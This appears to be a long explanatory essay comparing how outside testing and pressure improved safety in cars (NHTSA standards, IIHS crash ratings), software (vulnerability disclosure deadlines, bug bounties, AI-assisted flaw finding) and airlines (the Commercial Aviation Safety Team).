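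Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed the claim that NHTSA retreated from making rules, arguing in Senate testimony in 2013 that the data do not show a slowdown in rules or a surge in recalls. The agency's own figures fit Mashaw and Harfst's account better, at least for the years after the interlock. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a NHTSA report on the federal motor vehicle safety standards, estimates that the safety equipment added to the average car since 1965 cost $560 in 1974 and only $605 in 1986, at 2019 prices.

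In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst blamed the legal environment, rather than industry pressure, for the change. The two are hard to separate, because companies or their trade associations brought all six cases that NHTSA lost.

The agency began issuing more rules again around 2000, mostly because Congress insisted. But many of the new rules required equipment that carmakers were already installing. In 2007, for example, about 20 percent of new cars and 49 percent of new light trucks and vans had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It became compulsory for all of them five years later. Such rules make the slowest companies catch up without provoking lawsuits. Mashaw and Harfst warn that waiting for the industry can lead to deaths, as they think it did with airbags.

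### How many lives the standards saved

Charles Kahane, a retired NHTSA statistician, estimates in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. He started from the agency's studies of individual technologies, many of which compared cars built just before and just after a model received the equipment.

Kahane estimates how many lives safety equipment saved by working backward from the deaths that actually happened. Suppose that 1,000 unbelted drivers would have died in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121 of them. If the remaining 879 had worn three-point belts, another 369 would have lived, and airbags would have saved 129 more, leaving 381 deaths. So when Kahane finds 381 belted drivers who died in cars with all this equipment, he infers that 619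 others survived because of it. Nobody can identify those survivors, and he calls this step "a leap of faith".

Safety equipment saved fewer than 1,000 lives in any year before 1968. The biggest increase came between 1984 and 1988, when the annual figure rose from 4,835 to about 11,300. Carmakers had been installing seat belts for years, but states were only then passing laws requiring people to wear them. Seat belts account for more than half of all the lives saved, which means the rules for carmakers depended on rules for drivers for much of their effect.

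The later report by Simons and colleagues covers 1968 to 2019 and raises the total to more than 860,000 lives saved. It attributes 64 percent of them to federal standards and the rest to equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily. NHTSA's press release announcing the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, wrongly credits the standards with all of them. In 1968, voluntary equipment accounted for 669 of the 812 lives saved. The standards' share first passed half in 1986.

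The split between voluntary and required equipment is rough. The researchers take the share of new cars that had a technology in the last model year before the government proposed a standard. They count that share as voluntary from then on and credit any later increase to the standard. Some of the voluntary equipment may have been a response to Nader, the government's purchasing rules or the threat of a law. Carmakers would also probably have put stability control in more cars after 2006 without a requirement, but the standard gets credit for the increase. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

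The benefits would exceed the costs even if the benefit estimates were far too high. The researchers put the cost of all this equipment over the 52 years, including the extra fuel needed to carry it, at just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars. They value the benefits at $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion if they count only avoided costs such as medical care, lost work and property damage, and leave out the value people place on their own lives and health.

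### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not made the roads safer overall. He reasoned that people drive less carefully when they feel better protected, a form of moral hazard, and that the extra crashes offset the benefit of safer cars.

Kahane's estimate can't refute this, because he assumes that people would have driven the same way without the equipment. But his figures suggest why the question was hard to settle in 1975. He estimates that safety equipment prevented only about 7 percent of potential deaths among car and light-truck occupants in 1974, while deaths fell by almost a fifth that year, during the energy crisis. Changes of that size could easily have hidden the small effect Peltzman was looking for.

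With several more decades of data, Kahane (2015) calculates that deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile driven fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Safer vehicles explain only part of this decline. His estimates imply that if cars had kept their 1960 equipment and nobody had worn a belt, deaths per billion miles would still have fallen by more than half, from about 43 in 1960 to about 19 in 2012. A large increase in reckless driving should have pushed that rate up.

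This is evidence against a complete offset, but it doesn't rule out a partial one. Better roads, better emergency care and less drunk driving may have hidden some extra risk-taking. The figures also cover only people in cars and light trucks, but bolder drivers also endanger pedestrians. More than 7,000 pedestrians still die on American roads each year, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

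## Do insurers' crash ratings change how cars are built?

Three associations of insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 to support road safety work by others. William Haddon, a physician who treated crash injuries as an engineering problem, became its president in 1969 and turned it into a research organization, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. In 1995 IIHS began publishing crash ratings for new cars.

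Auto insurers still pay for all of IIHS's work. According to IIHS's *Membership*, it has more than 100 member companies, which write 94 percent of private car liability premiums in the United States and contribute in proportion to those premiums. Insurers gain from safer cars because they pay many of the medical bills and injury claims after a crash. But an insurer that funded crash tests by itself would also reduce its rivals' claims. Because almost the whole market shares the cost, few companies can benefit without contributing.

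### How a rating works

IIHS buys a car from a dealer and crashes it under a published protocol. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, after a frontal crash engineers measure how far the damage reached into the space where people sit, and they read sensors that record the forces on the dummy's head, neck, chest and legs. Greasepaint on the dummy shows what it hit. Engineers also consider near misses, because a taller or shorter person might have been hurt. IIHS then publishes a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Cars that do best across its tests earn a Top Safety Pick award, which carmakers often use in their advertising.

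IIHS needs neither the carmaker's consent nor legal power to test a car, because anyone can buy one and crash it. Buying from a dealer also makes it hard for a company to cheat with a specially prepared sample, a risk UL ran when manufacturers supplied the products it tested.

IIHS relies on carmakers' cooperation to cover more models. A company can run some tests itself and send in the video and sensor data, and IIHS decides the rating. Under IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), companies without a track record can do this only for the passenger-side version of one test, and only after the car has earned a good rating in IIHS's own driver-side test. IIHS destroys the detailed data after settling on a rating, so outsiders can't check its judgment later.

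### The small overlap test

In the original 1995 test, 40 percent of the car's width strikes a barrier. About half of the first vehicles tested were rated marginal or poor, but by 2012 virtually all new ones were rated good. Drivers of good-rated cars were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured these drivers involved only the front corner of the car, as when it clips a tree. The parts that absorb a crash are mostly in the middle half of a car's front, so a blow to the corner can miss them and push the front wheel back into the driver's footwell.

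IIHS therefore introduced the small overlap test, in which a quarter of a car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Only about 10 percent of the first vehicles tested were rated good, and 40 percent were rated poor (IIHS, 2023, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*). Some of those rated poor had been Top Safety Picks. Mercedes-Benz objected that the test represented an "unusually severe and correspondingly uncommon" accident (Mays, 2012, *Tougher IIHS Crash Test Could Mean Fewer Top Safety Picks*). Honda said it would design cars to pass but warned that the changes could affect ride, handling and fuel economy.

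The ratings seem to have affected sales almost at once. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports on interviews that IIHS conducted after the Volvo S60 did well. Dealers who gave sales figures had sold 41 percent more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before. In a similar survey, Subaru dealers reported a 14 percent rise for the Forester, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which had done badly, fell by only 2 percent. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, its president concluded that "safety sells," the opposite of what carmakers had concluded from Ford's 1956 campaign. A week or so of sales is weak evidence of lasting demand, but the carmakers behaved as though the ratings mattered.

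By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. Two-thirds of 2017 models earned one, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested did. Other causes can't easily explain this improvement, because no other organization ran such a test and companies strengthened several models, including the Honda CR-V and Toyota Camry, without waiting for the next full redesign.

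Sheehan-Connor, an economist outside IIHS, also presents evidence that carmakers responded to its tests with safer vehicles and that buyers shifted toward those with high ratings (*Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety*, 2022).

### Do the ratings predict who survives?

A car that does well in a laboratory crash test could still protect people badly on the road. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, checked for this using frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers killed by the number involved in police-reported crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

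Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The figure was 11 percent for acceptable vehicles and 5 percent for marginal ones, though the 5 percent difference was not statistically significant. The step from acceptable to good seems to have made little difference. Federal databases don't identify small overlap crashes, so the researchers had to count every kind of frontal crash, and the benefit in small overlap crashes alone is probably larger. But cars with good ratings may also have been better in ways the study didn't adjust for.

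Both researchers work for IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its ratings matter. There is less independent evidence. Harless and Hoffer (2007), in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, studied vehicles from the 1987 to 2001 model years. Careful drivers may choose particular models, which would make those models look safer than they are. To reduce this problem, Harless and Hoffer compared different versions of the same model that had received different ratings.

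The ratings of both IIHS and NHTSA predicted drivers' risk of death in passenger cars but not in trucks, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007). Trucks with the worst ratings had lower death rates on average than trucks with the best. Harless and Hoffer, who did the study, urged caution about the IIHS results because few models had been through the IIHS test more than once. The study also predates the small overlap test.

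Another study, *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers*, found no association between IIHS's side ratings and whether adults in the back seat survived. But only 172 of the passengers in that analysis were in rated vehicles, too few to rule out a benefit.

### Where the figure of 48,352 lives comes from

In June 2026 IIHS estimated that improvements made in response to its tests had saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) compared deaths per registered vehicle between good-rated vehicles and all lower-rated ones, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated vehicles on the road had never risen.

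Schumacher and colleagues estimate that a good rating reduces deaths among people wearing seat belts in side crashes by 47 percent. Suppose 1,000 such people die in a year when 80 percent of rated vehicles have a good rating, up from 20 percent when the test began. If no vehicles had a good rating, about 1,603 people would have died. With the original 20 percent, about 1,452 would have died, so the increase in good vehicles saved about 452 lives.

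The calculation credits IIHS with the whole increase, which assumes that carmakers would otherwise have made no progress on these crashes for a quarter of a century. That is unlikely, because NHTSA has published its own crash ratings since the late 1970s and federal standards became stricter during the period. Schumacher and colleagues tried to separate some of these influences by counting only vehicles with frontal airbags and, after the relevant federal rules, only those that also had side airbags and stability control. They also argue that NHTSA's main tests came long enough before or after IIHS's to distinguish the effects of each.

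The original 1995 test accounts for 24,920 of the estimated lives saved, more than half of the total. But carmakers also faced similar tests in other countries, so many might have strengthened their cars without IIHS. The small overlap tests, which nobody else ran, account for fewer than 3,800. The lives saved that can most clearly be credited to IIHS are therefore a small share of the total, though these tests are newer and have had less time to save lives.

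Seat belt use is another difficulty, because people in lower-rated vehicles wore belts less. The researchers therefore calculated the effects for belted and unbelted people separately. But the paper describes dividing deaths by the number of registered vehicles, which doesn't account for how many people in those vehicles wore belts. Good-rated vehicles could have had fewer unbelted deaths simply because they carried fewer unbelted people. This may have inflated the estimate for unbelted people, who make up more than half of the lives saved. The researchers also didn't adjust for drivers' age and sex or vehicle weight, though most of their results were close to those of earlier studies that did.

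Other errors probably make the total too low. The calculation leaves out much of the benefit of the side airbags that IIHS's side test encouraged carmakers to install. It also omits unrated vehicles, some of which may have improved because of the tests. Alternative calculations gave totals from about 50,000 to 55,000, but they all assumed that the share of good vehicles would have stayed the same without IIHS, so this range greatly understates the uncertainty.

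IIHS (2026) values the lives saved at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers contributed over the period. The comparison leaves out what carmakers spent on stronger vehicles. It also doesn't measure the insurers' return, because most of the benefit went to the people who survived and their families. Even if IIHS deserved credit for only a tenth of the lives, its tests would have been very cheap for what they achieved.

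### Designing to the test

Carmakers sometimes improved only what IIHS measured. After the small overlap test began, IIHS engineers noticed that some vehicles had extra structures on the driver's side, where the barrier hit, and none on the passenger's. For *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, Mays asked every major carmaker whether it had done this. Honda said it gave both sides the same protection. Toyota declined to answer because the information was proprietary.

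IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, all with good ratings on the driver's side (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The damage reached 13 inches farther into the RAV4 than it had on the driver's side, and a door came open. On the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches. Only these two looked different from side to side with their bumper covers off, but the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 also did substantially worse on the passenger's side, so inspection could not reliably show which vehicles protected passengers less well.

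IIHS was partly responsible, because it had encouraged companies to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them fix more vehicles quickly. This was reasonable, since every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. But more than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and some carmakers had shown little sign of protecting them without a test.

In 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger's side and required a good or acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), and none had the severe structural weakness of the worst SUVs. Most vehicles now earn a good rating on both sides. The earlier uneven reinforcement was bad for passengers, but it is some of the clearest evidence that the test itself changed how companies built cars.

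IIHS could have made the test harder to anticipate, as it did with its roof test, where it chose at random which side to crush so that carmakers had to strengthen both. It has more often responded by adding tests or making old ones harder. Back-seat protection had fallen behind, so in 2022 IIHS added a second dummy there in its original frontal test. Carmakers now struggle more with that test than with the small overlap test, according to The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers’ Butts*.

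The crash ratings also leave out the danger a vehicle poses to others. By one estimate, an extra 1,000 pounds can raise the risk of death in the other vehicle by almost half. IIHS's frontal test represents a collision between vehicles of equal weight, so the ratings don't count the protection a heavy vehicle's weight gives in a crash with a lighter one. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used Texas sales and crash records to estimate what would happen if the ratings did count it. By their estimate, the ratings would describe buyers' own risk more accurately but would encourage them to choose heavier vehicles, which would put everyone else at greater risk. Leaving out the protection from weight may therefore be better for the public, even though it makes the ratings less complete.

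### When the law catches up

From 1973, a federal rule required a car's roof to withstand 1.5 times the vehicle's weight. In Senate testimony, IIHS (2008) argued for at least 3 times. NHTSA adopted that figure for most cars in 2009, and the same year IIHS introduced a roof rating that required 4 times the vehicle's weight for a good result. By 2022 virtually all vehicles met the IIHS requirement. IIHS ended the test, explaining that the new federal standard was similar to its own requirements.

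Federal law had only partly caught up with IIHS's ratings. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that a strength of 3, the federal minimum for lighter vehicles, would have earned a marginal rating from IIHS. The comparison is inexact because the federal test crushes both sides of the roof and IIHS crushed only one. For vehicles rated at more than 6,000 pounds fully loaded, the federal minimum is still 1.5, which IIHS would have rated poor.

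NHTSA's *Evaluation of FMVSS No. 216a, Roof Crush Resistance, Upgraded Standard* (Kweon 2020) estimates that raising a roof's strength by an amount equal to the vehicle's weight cuts the odds of severe injury in a rollover by about 14 percent for people who stay inside the vehicle. IIHS's earlier studies had put the reduction in injuries at 22 percent for cars and 34 percent for midsize SUVs. Even on the lower estimate, the difference between a roof that withstands three times the vehicle's weight and one that withstands four matters. Carmakers may keep building roofs to the higher level, but IIHS no longer checks, and the law allows them to go back to weaker ones.

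## How did security researchers get software makers to fix flaws?

IIHS can test any car it can buy from a dealer. Security researchers in the 1990s had much the same freedom, because anyone with a copy of a program could look for flaws in it. But a carmaker could lose sales over a bad crash rating, while a software maker could usually ignore a report of a flaw.

The L0pht was a group of hackers who shared a loft in Boston. About half of them worked at some point for BBN, a company that had helped build the early internet. They took apart the software BBN bought, found flaws and asked the vendors to fix them. "Early on, they wouldn't do anything," one member says in the oral history *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'* (Fisher, 2018). Other vendors sued researchers or threatened to, according to the security company Duo.

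Ignoring a report often made financial sense for software makers. Fixing a flaw took programmers away from new features, and announcing the fix told customers that the product was defective. If an attacker found the same flaw, customers would suffer most of the damage.

Finding flaws took skill but not much money. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist and friend of the group, told Fisher that government officials used to assume most attackers couldn't afford the necessary equipment. They changed their minds after visiting the L0pht and realizing that people could salvage the equipment from dumpsters. The hackers also didn't need to have written an operating system to find holes in one.

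### From secrecy to deadlines

A researcher who finds a flaw can report it privately and let the vendor decide when to fix it. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes the details at once, sometimes with code that demonstrates the flaw. In the 1990s, many researchers did this on Bugtraq, an email list. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, then publishes once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

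A vendor that expects a flaw to stay secret can put off a month of work on a fix indefinitely, but a vendor facing a 90-day deadline must finish in that time or let customers learn of the flaw while they have no patch. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6 percent on average when a flaw became public, and by more if no patch was ready. No law has to authorize this penalty, but the threat of publication works only if the vendor believes that the researcher will publish even when doing so might put users at risk.

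The L0pht came to coordinated disclosure through a dispute with Microsoft. Christien Rioux, a member known as Dildog, published a serious flaw in the Internet Explorer 4 browser along with code that exploited it. Microsoft made the group an offer only after it had shown that it would publish without permission. In an email, the company offered to fix such flaws if the hackers reported them to it first, and they could then publish. Chris Wysopal, another member, remembers this as the first coordinated disclosure.

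On May 19, 1998, seven members of the L0pht testified at what the National Security Archive (2019) calls the Senate's first hearing on cybersecurity. According to the BBC's *Exposing the hidden history of computer hacking*, they believed they could stop the internet for a couple of days with 30 minutes' work. The hearing brought them much attention, but Congress did not then set standards for software as it had for cars after the Nader scandal.

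Researchers and the organizations that worked with them wrote their own rules. In 2000, a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to respond to a report. The same year, the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that passed reports to vendors, said it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed.

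### Microsoft and the worms

By 2001 Microsoft had a center for handling reported flaws, but the company objected to how much researchers published about them. Scott Culp, who managed the center, made Microsoft's case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). Over the previous year, Code Red, Nimda and other worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, had caused billions of dollars of damage. Culp pointed out that every one of these worms exploited a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some used the published code and file names. He wanted researchers to tell users which products had a flaw and how to protect themselves, but to leave out instructions for exploiting it.

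Large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in his newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001), accused Microsoft of leading an effort to restrict information about flaws. That November Microsoft announced a coalition to put Culp's ideas into practice. Its members included @Stake, the security company that the L0pht had joined the year before.

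Culp also admitted that vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier, and that few users had installed them. Pressure on vendors could not have prevented that part of the damage. It also did little to make companies write safer software, because a disclosure deadline applies only after somebody has found a flaw.

In January 2002, three months after Culp's essay, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo telling them to put security ahead of new features. The company then paused work on Windows while its programmers looked for flaws.

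Schneier gives the hackers much of the credit for Microsoft's change. In a press article excerpted in Seenthis' *L0pht in Transition*, he says that without tools like the group's password-cracking program, Microsoft "would still be belittling, insulting and suing researchers." He may be right about how the company treated researchers, but the timing of Gates's memo suggests that the worms mattered more to that decision. Hackers had been embarrassing Microsoft for years, and Gates wrote the memo within months of Code Red and Nimda. The worms hurt Microsoft's customers, and Culp had written that a vendor's main duty was to its customers rather than to "a self-described security community". Researchers probably deserve most of the credit for getting Microsoft to answer reports and release patches, while angry customers probably did more to change how it built software. But even this rough division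 is uncertain, because the worms relied on researchers' published work.

### Do vendors patch faster under pressure?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides the main statistical evidence. They found that once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws. Open-source projects, which let anyone read their code, patched faster than companies that kept theirs secret.

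The raw data seem to show the opposite. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted data that the same researchers had shared and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than those reported only to the vendor. One possible reason is that people who found dangerous flaws were more likely to keep them private, and vendors fixed those flaws faster because of the danger. The estimate of two and a half times therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences.

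Project Zero, a team of researchers that Google created in 2014, sets deadlines for fixing the serious flaws it finds in widely used software, including software made by other companies. Because Google competes with Microsoft and Apple, the outsider enforcing the norm on them is also a rival producer, and it could be tempted to be harsher on competitors. In 2015, Google promised to treat all vendors "strictly equally" and said its own Chrome and Android were subject to the same deadline (Google, 2015). A fixed deadline makes favoritism easier to spot, but the team still chooses whose products to examine.

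Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reported how vendors had responded to 376 flaws since 2019. Vendors had 90 days to release a patch, or 104 if they promised to release it by then. Of the fixed flaws in his main comparison, vendors patched 84 percent within 90 days and another 10 percent in the extra two weeks. Google took 44 days on average, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Between 2019 and 2021, the average for all vendors fell from 67 days to 52. One flaw missed its deadline in 2021, down from an average of nine a year in the previous two years.

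Much of this improvement came from vendors other than Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux. The other vendors' average fell from 63 days to 29, but Schoen warns that this drop may only reflect a change in which companies' products his colleagues examined. If the mix of flaws had stayed as it was in 2019, the combined average for Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux would have fallen from about 68 days to 62.

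Project Zero gave every vendor the same deadline, so we can't tell from its figures how long the fixes would have taken without one. Schoen also thinks vendors may treat his team's reports as special because they are reliable and come with a credible threat to publish. An unknown researcher with the same deadline might have had less success. Even so, very few vendors missed the deadline, which would be hard to explain if they had felt free to ignore it.

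### Does publication help attackers?

Culp's objection has some support. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that vendors responded quickly to disclosure but that it also increased attacks. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute later studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. They found that publishing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the problem with more urgency, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

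The Kenna study is an argument against full disclosure, especially disclosure that includes working code. It bears less on coordinated disclosure, where the patch usually comes first. A patch also carries risk, because attackers can study it to learn what it fixed. Project Zero therefore changed its policy in 2020 to wait until day 90 to publish, even if the vendor had patched the flaw on day 20 (Willis, 2020). This gave users more time to install the patch before the full details became public.

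Keeping an unpatched flaw secret also harms people, since an attacker may already know about it. These victims are harder to count, because a company that never learns how an intruder got in can't report which flaw the intruder used.

### From lawsuits to bounties

Software makers still threatened researchers after Gates's memo. In July 2002 a member of a research group called SNOsoft published code that exploited a flaw in Hewlett-Packard's Tru64 Unix operating system. The company had known about the flaw for months and done nothing, according to Netragard, a security firm whose history goes back to SNOsoft's founders. Hewlett-Packard threatened to sue under American copyright law but soon backed down.

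Many hackers were by then becoming security professionals. Goerzen and Coleman argue in *Wearing Many Hats* that negotiating the rules for publishing flaws helped them become accepted as trustworthy experts. Hackers who had shamed vendors into fixing bugs later helped the industry develop disclosure procedures and bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. Moussouris, a friend of the L0pht, helped Microsoft start its first bounty programs in 2013 and worked on ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard for disclosure published in 2014. Another standard covers how vendors should investigate and fix the flaws they learn about.

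Companies also began to offer safe harbors, which are promises not to sue researchers who follow certain rules. These promises do not bind prosecutors, but in 2022 the US Justice Department told its attorneys not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Some AI companies now also pay for reports of flaws in their models.

Bounties gave researchers a reason to report flaws to vendors, but also gave vendors more control over their critics. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes how companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd earn money by connecting hackers with clients. It cites earlier research that found these platforms shape hackers' working conditions and effectively turn them into gig workers. A researcher who needs the next payment may hesitate to publish against a client's wishes. UL's reliance on manufacturers' fees raised similar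 doubts about its independence.

### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, an open-source data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In February 2026 he ended its bounty program after a flood of AI-written reports describing flaws that did not exist. The reports then improved but kept coming. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says each one takes hours or days to assess, and that several people often send him the same finding because they use the same tools. Once he has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

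In April 2026 Anthropic added to this work on a much larger scale with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in their own software. Within weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 possible high- or critical-severity flaws. People checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 91 percent were real, though only 62 percent were as severe as the model had estimated. By May 22 Anthropic had reported about 530 flaws of this severity to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some patches that maintainers did not announce. But it acknowledged that it was adding to an "already-overloaded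 security ecosystem", and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

The backlog grew after May, when Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 open-source projects (Coopersmith, 2026). By late November the total had reached 5,087 in 680 projects, and Anthropic could confirm patches for only 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The security company VulnCheck questions how many of the findings are useful. Five months into the project, it counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's records, but more than 202 findings that were duplicates or that Anthropic had withdrawn. Stenberg confirmed only one of the model's five findings in curl as a security flaw.

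Attackers can use AI too, which weakens the case for a 90-day wait. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old deadlines relied on two people being unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and that this is no longer true. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will normally publish high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them, and others after 45. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress. It also commits the company to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports.

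Project Zero is shortening its deadline more slowly. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Vendors had warned that an abrupt change would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also feared that the deadline would make companies fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones, and that companies unable to meet it would stop trying.

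The team has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret mainly creates a false sense of security. The problem is worse for open-source software, where a fix may appear in the public code before users receive it. In Schoen's data for 2019 to 2021, fixes to WebKit, the engine in Apple's browser, were public for an average of 61 days before Apple released them, compared with 25 days for Chrome.

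Even a vague hint may now be enough to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays the experience of a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. That raises a question about Project Zero's practice, begun as a trial in 2025, of naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The name tells an attacker much less than the programmer knew, but it does reveal which product has a serious flaw.

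Shorter deadlines won't help if rushed patches break things. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that companies and researchers had published more than 100,000 flaws by November 13, over twice the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly release. In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, and press reports linked them to hurried patching. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought that month that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

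Deadlines were designed for companies that could fix a flaw but preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who want to fix their software but don't have the time, so a threat to publish does little to help them. Anthropic tries to include a candidate patch with its reports, which is more useful to them. It has also been lenient about its own deadline. In November it disclosed that it had not yet published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. This may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but it left users unaware of flaws that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, attackers were increasingly likely to find.

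## What happens when airlines and regulators work on safety together?

Security researchers got software makers to act by threatening to publish the makers' mistakes, whereas American aviation relies heavily on a promise that people who report an honest mistake will usually escape punishment. These aviation reports are used in a joint safety effort between the industry and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers and also runs air traffic control. Government and industry formed the main joint body for airline safety, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in 1997.

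Before then, the FAA often issued a rule after a series of similar crashes. Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, brought down several airliners in the 1970s and 1980s, so in 1988 the agency gave airlines five years to install detectors. The last such accident was in 1994, according to *Air Traffic Control Association*, a speech from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't order them.

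That approach suited a recurring problem with a technical solution. But by the mid-1990s fatal accidents were rare and their causes varied, so a rule written after one crash might do little to prevent the next. Hart (2011), in *Transferability of Successful Aviation Risk Management Processes?*, explains that the fatal accident rate had stopped falling, while forecasters expected flying to double within 15 to 20 years. If the rate stayed constant, the number of fatal accidents, which is what the public pays attention to, would double too.

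People were already alarmed about airline safety. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and CAST adopted the goal. The fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

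### How CAST chooses safety measures

CAST has two chairs, one from industry and one from government. Its members include airlines, aircraft and engine makers, pilots' unions, the FAA and the Defense Department. Each member sends officials senior enough to commit their organization to specific actions. Membership is voluntary, but once the group agrees on a measure, it expects every member to support it.

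The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) started with the types of accident that killed the most people. The first was controlled flight into terrain, in which pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground or water. From 1987 to 1996, these crashes killed about 2,400 people worldwide, nearly a third of all deaths on airliners, according to CAST's overview slides.

In fall 1997 CAST set up a team to analyze these crashes. The team chose ten well-documented cases from several countries and wrote out each one as a detailed sequence of events. It looked for everything that people had done wrong or failed to do, including problems that the official investigators had not identified. It then proposed ways to prevent each problem and estimated how well they would work. For example, a pilot might misread a chart and descend too early in cloud. A better procedure that led the other pilot to check the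 altitude could prevent the crash, as could an alarm in the control tower that alerted the controller or an alarm in the cockpit that warned the crew to climb.

The team finished in November 1998 with 106 possible measures. A second team considered whether each was technically possible, affordable and workable in daily operations, and whether it would take too long, need lengthy rulemaking or meet public opposition. That left eight projects. CAST's completed work on various types of accident includes terrain alarms for pilots, low-altitude alarms for controllers and more precise guidance for landing.

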